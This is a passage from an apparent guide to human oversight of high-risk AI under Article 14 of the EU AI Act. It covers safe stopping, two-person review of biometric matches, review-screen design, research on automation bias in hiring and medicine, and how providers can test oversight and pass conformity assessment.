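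These controls should not depend on the component that has failed. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an expert contribution from the German technology association, describes it as the provider's duty to set constraints that the system cannot override. Article 14 does not mention such constraints, but they are good engineering. In the hiring example, separate software could hold the rejection letters, so that a fault in the screening tool could not release them.

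Point (d) also includes the decision not to use the system at all. A recruiter can choose this only if the work can go on without the system, so the employer's recruitment software must let a recruiter process a vacancy by hand.

AESIA is stricter than some lawyers about when people should use these functions. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, and it is wary of relying on later reversal because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. For the CV-screening tool, this would mean reading all 14,000 rejections instead of relying on alerts and a sample. AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, while the provider builds whatever each level needs. But Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before sale, so the provider should not offer a fully automatic setting that its own risk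 assessment rules out.

### When a stop button causes harm

People and other software depend on the system, so stopping it can cause harm. For this reason, Article 14(4)(e) requires that the system can come to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define the term, but in practice it means that the stopped system endangers nobody while people arrange a replacement. AESIA therefore recommends both a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan for the process that depended on it.

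If the CV-screening tool stops in the middle of a batch, new applications may go unread until after the deadline. The letter software might also treat a missing result as a rejection. In a safe state, the system still accepts applications, holds all unsent rejections, marks which CVs it has screened and shows the employer how many are waiting for a human reader.

When someone stops the head-scan tool, the scans should return to the ordinary queue with the label "not analysed". Without that label, staff could assume that the tool had checked an unflagged scan and found nothing wrong. An insulin pump is harder to stop safely, because a patient can die from too much insulin if it keeps running or from a lack of insulin if it is switched off. One solution is to switch to a basic dose that the doctor has set in advance and sound an alarm.

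For physical equipment, cutting the power may be the most dangerous choice. If an AI-controlled robot arm is holding a heavy part above a worker, the arm may fall when it loses power. The machinery standard on BSI's page *Safety of machinery: prevention of unexpected start-up* covers stored energy, such as gravity and compressed springs, and outside forces such as wind, as well as the power supply. In a safe state, brakes hold the load or lower it slowly, and nothing can set the machine moving while someone is within reach. The controller must therefore not resume by itself when its connection returns.

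### Enforcing the two-person check

The provider of a remote biometric identification system can enforce the two-person rule of Article 14(5) far more reliably through software than by relying on staff to follow the instructions. DIN's table of contents includes headings on preventing unreviewed identifications by technical means and on the independence of reviewers.

At a stadium entrance, the check could work like this:

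1. The system finds a possible match and holds it. The guards at the gate see nothing yet.
2. A first reviewer logs in under their own name, compares the camera image with the stored photograph and chooses "same person", "different person" or "cannot tell".
3. A second reviewer does the same from another account, without seeing the first answer. The software refuses a second answer from the same account.
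4. The system alerts the guards only if both reviewers chose "same person". Any other combination closes the case.
5. The system records who gave which answer, as Article 12 requires for these systems.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second can prevent many wrong confirmations. Suppose the cameras produce 1,000 false matches a year and each reviewer alone would wrongly confirm one in ten. If their errors are independent, 10 false matches get through, compared with 100 if the second reviewer always copies the first. The real number will probably lie between the two, because a stranger who closely resembles the person on the list may fool both reviewers. Software cannot tell whether two colleagues share a password, or whether they have the competence, training and authority that the Act requires.

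The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum depends on EU or national law, so a police force cannot switch off the second verification just because it is short of staff. A sensible provider delivers the system with this verification switched on and lets an authorised administrator disable it only after recording the legal basis. The rest of Article 14 still applies under the exception, so an officer working alone must be able to understand a match and reject it.

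Providers should not use AESIA's guide to decide whether their system falls under this rule. The guide distinguishes "identification", a search of a whole population, from "recognition", a search of a limited group, but the Act does not make this distinction. A shop that compares every visitor's face with photographs of 200 banned customers is still identifying people under the Act, even though it searches a small group.

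### A bad and a good review screen

In the hiring example, a bad review screen might list fifty applicants per page, each with a name, a score and a red "reject" label, above a button marked "approve all". The recruiter could approve a year's 14,000 rejections with 280 clicks and never open a CV. A provider or an inspector can look for signs of each fault in such a screen.

| Bad design | How the fault shows in use | Better design |
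|---|---|---|
| One button approves a whole page | Fifty approvals carry the same time stamp | The recruiter decides each flagged case separately |
| The CV is behind a link | Recruiters approve rejections without opening the CV | The CV appears next to the facts that the tool took from it |
| The score has no explanation | Two recruiters treat the same score of 60 differently | The screen states what the score compares and what would have changed the result |
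| Approval takes one click, an override takes a long form | Recruiters hardly ever override, even when the error is plain | Both take the same effort, with a short list of reasons |
| Letters go out at midnight, reviewed or not | Applicants complain before anyone has opened their case | A letter in a flagged case waits for the recruiter's decision |
| An override changes only the screen | A shortlisted applicant receives a rejection letter | The override also reaches the letter and calendar software, and the screen confirms it |
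| There is no way to report a pattern | Recruiters correct the same error every week | A report button sends similar cases to the provider |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for such tools, including whether the design keeps a human in control of individual decisions and who is responsible for oversight. The bad screen fails on control because the recruiter controls pages rather than decisions. Responsibility is easy to overlook when several recruiters share the work, so the better screen assigns every flagged case to a named person.

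The better screen takes up more of the recruiters' time, so it should also make the work bearable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into what makes work good, treats the overseer's motivation and engagement as something designers have to plan for. The provider could, for example, tell recruiters when an applicant they rescued from rejection gets the job.

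To test whether a screen works, the provider also needs what AESIA calls a forced-error mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs and record how people respond. The aid system might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to spot it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision about a real person. Employers can also use the mode to train new recruiters.

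### What the instructions for use must say

However good the screen, the deployer needs to know how the provider expects people to use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the full list of what the instructions for use must contain. For the CV-screening tool, the items that bear on oversight would include:

- the intended purpose, and foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, such as approving rejections in bulk;
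- the accuracy that the employer can expect and what may lower it, for example that one rejection in twenty is wrong and that career breaks make errors more likely;
- where appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups, such as older applicants;
- how to interpret the scores and explanations;
- the oversight measures themselves, including the alerts, the delay before letters go out, the monthly sample and the intervention functions;
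- any changes to the tool that the provider planned when it first assessed the system's conformity;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Some of this material already exists when the provider writes the instructions. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches engineering practices to the items in Article 13 and shows that explanation techniques serve several of those items.

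Article 13 requires the provider to state the computing resources that the system needs, but it does not expressly require an estimate of the staff time. The provider should include one anyway, because without it an employer could read the instructions, buy the right servers and still not know that it needs a recruiter for five hours a week.

The instructions also need to be specific, for example: "Before any letter goes out, a recruiter reads each flagged CV in full. Allow five minutes per CV. If flagged cases are waiting after five working days, do not release the letters." The employer can plan staffing around that text, and an inspector can check whether anyone followed it. "A human should review the tool's recommendations" is too vague for either purpose.

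The instructions required by Article 13 are written for deployers, so they may end up with the employer's legal or purchasing department and never reach the recruiter. The most important points therefore belong on the review screen as well. The draft oversight standard has a separate heading for training material. AESIA suggests publishing the instructions on a web page or wiki with a change log, and generating as much of them as possible from the software. Otherwise an update may move the override button while the instructions still describe the old screen.

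## How often people catch an AI system's errors

A well-designed review screen gives overseers a chance to catch errors, but only experiments can show how often they do. Most results so far are discouraging. Article 14 names one cause, automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this bias has technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can interact. A provider should therefore not expect any single feature to remove it.

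### Oversight as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe decisions based on unclear evidence, such as whether a faint sound occurred. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the "signal" is an error in the system's output. The overseer either steps in or doesn't, and the output is either wrong or correct, which gives four possible results.

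In the hiring example, suppose a recruiter reviews all 14,000 rejections, catches 30% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the correct ones.

| | Recruiter overturns it | Recruiter lets it stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejection | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Correct rejection | 665 | 12,635 | 13,300 |
| Total | 875 | 13,125 | 14,000 |

The reviewer overrides 30% of the system's wrong rejections (the detection rate) and 5% of its correct ones (the false override rate). Only 210 of the 875 overrides, or 24%, are right. There are 19 correct rejections for every wrong one, so even a small false override rate produces many mistakes.

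Both rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is how much evidence of an error they need before they step in. The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For the recruiter, this gives −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. A person who guessed would score zero.

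If the employer tells the recruiter to be more critical, the threshold falls but sensitivity does not improve. If the detection rate doubles to 60%, the false override rate rises to about 19%. The recruiter then catches 420 wrong rejections but also overturns about 2,570 correct ones, so only one override in seven is right. If a better screen raises sensitivity to 2, the recruiter can catch about 447 wrong rejections with no more false overrides than before. Providers should look for measures that raise sensitivity, and treat the threshold as a choice about which mistakes matter more. Benk (2026) describes that choice for analysts who look for suspects, where a low threshold risks false accusations and a high one may delay a critical intervention.

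Accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight because it mixes sensitivity with the threshold, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. In the hiring example, the recruiter's review raises the number of wrong decisions from 700 to 1,155 (490 missed errors plus 665 false overrides). But a missed error may deprive an applicant of a job, while a false override may result in one unnecessary interview for the employer. The review is worthwhile if the benefit of correcting one wrong rejection outweighs the harm of about three false overrides.

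The 30% and 5% rates are invented. No experiment has measured both rates for recruiters who use a real screening tool, so the evidence must come from related tasks.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how biased recommendations influence people who screen CVs. They recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, 528 of whom provided usable data. Most had little or no hiring experience. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which let the researchers exclude anyone who wasn't paying attention.

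Without AI, participants favoured White candidates about half the time for high-status jobs. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for these jobs, participants favoured them 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White candidates, the figure fell to 9%. With a less biased AI, which favoured White candidates in about 74% of its recommendations, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them in some conditions.

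These figures measure how much the AI influenced participants, not how often they caught its errors. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was wrong, and a participant with four minutes and no strong preference had little reason to disagree with the AI. The error appeared only in the pattern over many choices, which a recruiter who sees one case at a time cannot notice. This supports AESIA's suggestion to chart rejection rates by group.

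The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a more complicated result when it studied professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. One group decided without AI, one worked with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one worked with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

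The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They had favoured women when deciding alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy laboratory, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

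Yet only about 55% of the time did these professionals choose the applicant the AI clearly recommended. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following the AI more often. In signal detection terms, they overrode the AI often but with low sensitivity, because their overrides depended partly on whom they already preferred.

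The two experiments differ in their participants, pay and tasks, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the gap between 90% and 55%. More important for a provider, in both experiments a biased recommendation changed who was chosen, and the person in charge did not reliably correct it. A provider that looks only at how often recruiters override the tool could mistake the professionals' frequent disagreement with it for effective oversight.

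### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments come closer to measuring how often people catch errors, because researchers know the right diagnosis and can plant mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received correct advice on every case, while the other half received advice with errors inserted in three of the six.

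Doctors offered correct ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

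Radiologists lost even more accuracy in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
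|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are the closest available to a detection rate, though they may be slightly too low because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The 30% in the hiring example falls within their range.

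Not every error that matches an AI tool's output comes from automation bias, because hard cases can mislead a doctor and a tool in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors who saw an assistant's wrong suggestions with doctors who did not. Diagnoses matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% of cases in the first group and 40.4% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and at least one author was affiliated with an AI company. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter measure from earlier research, counting only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed to the system's wrong answer.

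People can also be misled by advice they think comes from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Susanne Gaube and others, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so removing the "AI" label would probably not help much.

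Scepticism about AI also offers limited protection against its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most doctors gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their attitude towards AI. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports somewhat more encouraging results. Experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, though their ability to tell the two apart was low.

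### What reduces automation bias

Researchers have tested most of the obvious remedies. Few have produced a clear benefit, and the best result comes from a display of uncertainty.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped.

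The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models of different families instead of showing ChatGPT's own confidence, so it could turn red when ChatGPT was confident but wrong. A provider could copy this design by having a second, independently built model check each rejection. The signal will fail when all the models make the same mistake, and it adds cost. Displaying only the tool's own confidence is a weaker measure, and Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent.

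Explanations of an AI system's output have not reliably helped people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses offered, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

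The same review found that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which suggests that an explanation is most useful when it points to something the overseer can verify. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, so the recruiter can check the tool's reading against the CV. A weighted list of factors gives the recruiter nothing to compare with the CV. Providers would still have to test this, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of explanation.

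The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for a fictional disease with the help of an AI. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told neither. Although the two statements are equivalent, drawing attention to the errors reduced the bias that students picked up from the AI. This result may not apply to recruiters doing real work. Gaudeul and colleagues warned the professionals in their study that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals did not follow it less than the fair one. A warning is easy to include, but a provider should not rely on it to control a serious risk.

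Having overseers decide before they see the AI's output is a more promising idea, but it may make some decisions worse. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which tested 70 US doctors, found no significant overall difference between the two orders. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

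The results are compatible, because deferring to the AI helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their AI scored 87% on its own. They also found that the doctor's answer could influence the AI's. When doctors entered their own diagnoses first, all of them reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent answer in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The provider should therefore withhold the overseer's first judgement from the system until the system has produced its own. In the hiring example, the overseer would also have to read the CV without seeing the tool's label, so the employer could realistically do this only for a sample or for flagged cases.

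Training has not solved the problem. In the 2025 ChatGPT trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the loss from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced that loss. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening candidates. The results suggested that the test could lead participants to select candidates who did not fit stereotypes 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

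Incentives are the largest gap in the evidence. The Joint Research Centre paid its participants according to the performance of an applicant they had chosen. They still relied on the AI badly, but the study did not compare different kinds of pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An employer that rewards recruiters for clearing cases quickly may therefore undo the benefit of a well-designed interface. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive, so time pressure may matter less than accountability, or only in some tasks.

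### Where people and AI do well together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination outperformed both mainly on tasks where people alone did better than the AI. Gaube and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that overseers can fail to catch errors.

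Trials with language models have partly followed this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. By 2026, Everett and colleagues had designed a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with the AI's. Doctors using either version of the system did clearly better than the 75% they scored with conventional resources, but they still did not beat the AI alone.

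People aided by AI can be much more accurate than people working alone. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a tool for reading lung samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, and readings improved more often than they worsened.

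In all these settings, the tool was usually right, and trained people examined each case themselves with the evidence in front of them, rather than clearing thousands of cases that the tool had already decided. The head-scan example resembles these settings as long as radiologists keep reading every scan, but the hiring example does not.

Such results are also limited as evidence about Article 14, because most of the benefit came from the AI correcting people, whereas oversight requires people to correct the AI. In the ear study, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their first diagnosis. Their final answer was right in only 33 of those 104 cases (32%), not far from the 24% in the hiring example. A provider can therefore have good evidence that doctors do better with its tool but almost no evidence that they would catch its errors.

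### Loss of skill

Overseers also need to be able to do the task without the system, and regular use may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres, who had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

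The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors would recover their skill after a period without AI. Even so, a drop of six percentage points among experienced doctors is large enough for a provider to take seriously. If the same happened with the head-scan tool, radiologists would become worse at finding the bleeds it misses and at taking over when someone stops it.

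A hospital could have radiologists read some scans before they see the tool's result, which would keep them in practice and show any decline in their skill. In the hiring example, the monthly sample could serve the same purpose if the screen hid the tool's result until the recruiter had decided. It is unknown whether this is enough practice to maintain a skill.

### What happens as errors become rarer

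A better tool makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to find. The table below keeps the recruiter's detection rate at 30% and the false override rate at 5%, and changes only the number of wrong rejections among the 14,000.

| Wrong rejections | Caught | Missed | Correct rejections overturned | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (5%) | 210 | 490 | 665 | 24% |
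| 140 (1%) | 42 | 98 | 693 | 6% |
| 14 (0.1%) | 4 | 10 | 699 | 0.6% |

A recruiter who learns that 94% of their overrides are mistaken will sensibly step in less often. If they raise their threshold until they overturn only 1% of correct rejections, their detection rate falls from 30% to about 11%, and they catch 16 of the 140 wrong rejections. This happens even though they are just as careful and just as able to tell wrong rejections from correct ones. The applicants are still much better off than before, with 124 missed errors instead of 490, but hardly any of the improvement comes from the oversight rather than the tool.

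Sensitivity may fall as well. A provider will probably fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that also look plausible to a person. The overseer also gets less practice at recognising errors and may become less attentive during long stretches without any. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use signal detection to study this loss of vigilance, because a falling detection rate alone does not show whether a person has become less sensitive or only more reluctant to respond. The economic model in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* makes the reasonable assumption that the overseer's capability decays precisely when the system is good.

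Experiments offer little direct evidence of how often people catch errors when errors are rare, because researchers usually plant far more errors than a good product would make. In the ChatGPT trials, half the cases given to some doctors contained errors, and in the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 mammograms did. The lung study is closer to real use, with errors in about 2% of readings, but its low rate of harm is mainly due to how seldom the tool was wrong. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors from a tool that seldom fails than they did in experiments with frequent errors.

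Rare errors also make it hard to notice that a system has got worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* notes that, without an alert, an overseer has to infer the change from sparse and partly random errors. If a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 100 cases rises from 10 to 15. A recruiter who catches 30% of errors would catch about three before the change and four or five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Software that adds up results over thousands of cases is much better suited to detecting the change.

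The most useful response to individual errors is to send the overseer the cases where errors are more common. In the plan for the hiring example, alerts selected 2,000 rejections, 350 of them wrong. If the recruiter still caught 30% of wrong rejections and overturned 5% of correct ones, they would catch 105 errors and overturn about 83 correct rejections. This would make 56% of their overrides right instead of 24%, even though they would be no better at judging CVs.

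The plan also included a random sample of 1,000 other rejections, in which the recruiter would catch about 9 of 29 errors. Together, the two measures would correct about 114 of the 700 wrong rejections and leave 586. A recruiter who caught every error in the reviewed rejections would have left just over 320. A provider that assumes perfect review would therefore underestimate the remaining errors by more than 260 a year for this one employer.

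## Testing that the oversight works and documenting it

A provider cannot look up how often recruiters using its screen catch errors, so it has to find out itself. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The tests must show that the system meets the Act's product requirements, including Article 14, but the Act does not specify whether real overseers have to take part.

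### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to show compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

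A checklist is cheap and needs no research skills, but oversight can fail even when every item on it is true. For example, a screen with an "approve all" button would pass an item that asked only whether recruiters can override the tool. The list also has no natural end. Langer and colleagues point out that it could go on to cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, in ever finer detail.

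An experiment measures the oversight itself but costs much more. The provider needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to plan and interpret the study, and may need several studies to learn which design works best. The results may also not carry over to other settings. For example, a detection rate measured among recruiters at a supermarket chain may be a poor guide to the rate in a hospital's personnel office.

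Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. A provider can be more precise about which method each question needs. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether the stop button halts screening without losing applications. To find out whether recruiters understand the scores, the provider can ask them to explain ten real outputs, which is better evidence than a signed training record. Only an experiment will show whether they catch wrong rejections.

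### A test for the hiring example

Test participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The provider's own staff know the tool's faults too well, and online volunteers have usually never screened a CV. Recruiters from several employers, including some who are new to the work, would be suitable. They should get only the training that the instructions for use describe.

Working conditions in the test should be realistic too. If the instructions allow five minutes per CV, the test should allow the same, and it should last a full working day because attention fades. If customers judge their recruiters on how quickly they fill posts, the test should also reward speed.

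The test cases can come from past applications, if data protection law allows their reuse, so that no applicant suffers from a planted error. The best errors to plant are ones the tool has made, because errors that an engineer invents may be too easy to spot. The provider can find real errors by having experienced recruiters read rejected CVs without seeing the tool's result. Under the plan for this employer, 350 of the 2,000 rejections that trigger an alert are wrong, so 17.5% of the test cases should also be wrong. The provider may tell participants that they are in a test, but not how many errors it contains.

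Separate rules on real-world testing cover tests on live applications before sale. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended those rules from Annex III systems to Annex I products, so the maker of the head-scan tool can also use them, subject to safeguards.

The provider has to set the pass mark before anyone sees the test results. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one. The pass mark should follow from the number of errors the provider has decided to tolerate. If it accepts at most 450 uncorrected wrong rejections a year at this employer, recruiters have to correct at least 250 of the 700. The alerts and the monthly sample show them about 379 wrong rejections, so they must catch at least 66% of the ones they see.

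A second limit is necessary, because a recruiter who overturned every rejection would catch every error. The provider might allow a false override rate (the share of correct rejections that recruiters overturn) of at most 10%. With the sensitivity assumed earlier, recruiters could detect 66% of errors only with a false override rate of about 24%, so they would fail the test unless their sensitivity improved.

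### How many errors to plant

A small test gives an unreliable answer. The number of planted errors needed to estimate a detection rate is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected rate, m is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. For a rate of 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 322.7, or 323 planted errors. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

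If 17.5% of the cases are wrong, it takes about 1,850 cases to get 323 errors, and reading them at five minutes each takes about 154 hours. The other 1,520 or so cases are correct rejections, enough to estimate a 5% false override rate to within about one percentage point.

The formula underestimates the sample needed because it assumes that each decision is independent. Some recruiters are more careful than others, so 16 decisions by one person provide less information than 16 by different people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of errors each person sees and ρ measures how much one person's decisions resemble each other. With 16 errors per recruiter and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.5. The test then needs about 807 errors and 51 recruiters, each working for roughly one day. If the provider recruited only 20 people, the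 margin of error would be about 8 percentage points instead of 5. The recruiters should also see different errors, or the result will describe only the 16 that everyone saw.

The margin of error also affects the pass mark. Recruiters whose true rate is 63% could easily get a measured rate of 67%, so the provider needs a measured rate of about 71% to be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 66%.

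If a tool seldom fails, nobody can run a test with a realistic share of errors. Collecting 323 missed bleeds would require more than 160,000 scans if the head-scan tool missed a bleed in one scan out of 500. The manufacturer has to plant errors at a higher rate than in real use and treat the result as optimistic, since radiologists may well catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

### Cases without a correct answer

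The test works only if someone knows which rejections are wrong, and experienced recruiters often disagree about a CV. The provider can have three recruiters judge each case independently and plant only errors that all three agree on. It should then report how many cases it left out. If the recruiters disagreed on 30% of the CVs, the detection rate applies only to the other 70%, which are probably easier to judge.

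Fairness is more difficult. Langer and colleagues note that it has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. One definition requires the same share of men and women to pass the screening, while another requires equally qualified people to have the same chance of passing. When the two groups' qualifications differ, a tool that considers qualifications generally cannot satisfy both. The provider has to choose a definition before the test and record why.

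The provider can also test for unequal treatment without deciding who deserved an interview. Half of the recruiters see a rejected CV with a man's name, and half see the same CV with a woman's name. If recruiters overturn the rejection more often for the man across many such pairs, the oversight is adding bias. The test detects only bias linked to the characteristics the provider varies, so a test that varies names will not detect bias against people with career breaks.

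The same approach helps with automation bias. Asking recruiters whether they are aware of it mostly shows whether they remember the training. A more informative test is to give similar recruiters the same CVs with and without the "reject" label and compare their decisions.

### When to repeat the test

How often to repeat such tests is an open question. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible times to do so. A provider should at least repeat the test when a new version of the model makes different errors, when the review screen changes, or when the provider starts selling to a different kind of customer. Even if nothing changes, a yearly test is sensible because recruiters may come to trust the tool more and lose practice at judging CVs themselves.

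When one employer takes on new staff, it can give them a short session in the tool's forced-error mode, since their arrival doesn't justify another test with 51 people. With only 20 planted errors, the margin of error around a 30% detection rate is about 20 percentage points, so the session would reveal a collapse in oversight but not a gradual decline.

The Act requires a new formal assessment when a system is substantially modified. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

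### Who assesses conformity

That formal step is the conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the check must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV-screening tool, and other Annex III systems outside biometrics | The provider |
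| Face recognition at a stadium, and other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body; the provider may do it alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications |
| Head-scan tool, and other Annex I products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

The provider of the CV-screening tool checks its own quality management and technical file, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the oversight before the first employer uses the tool, so unless the provider tests the oversight, there may be no evidence by then that it works.

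The European Union eased part of this work in the Omnibus by letting all small and medium-sized enterprises use simplified quality management, which only microenterprises could use before. The provider in the hiring example would qualify if it had fewer than 250 employees, but its oversight would still have to meet the same standard.

The notified body that examines the head-scan tool as a medical device also examines its compliance with the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, bodies designated only under product laws may do this, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the tool has to comply, so the manufacturer should ask early whether its notified body is applying for designation under the AI Act itself.

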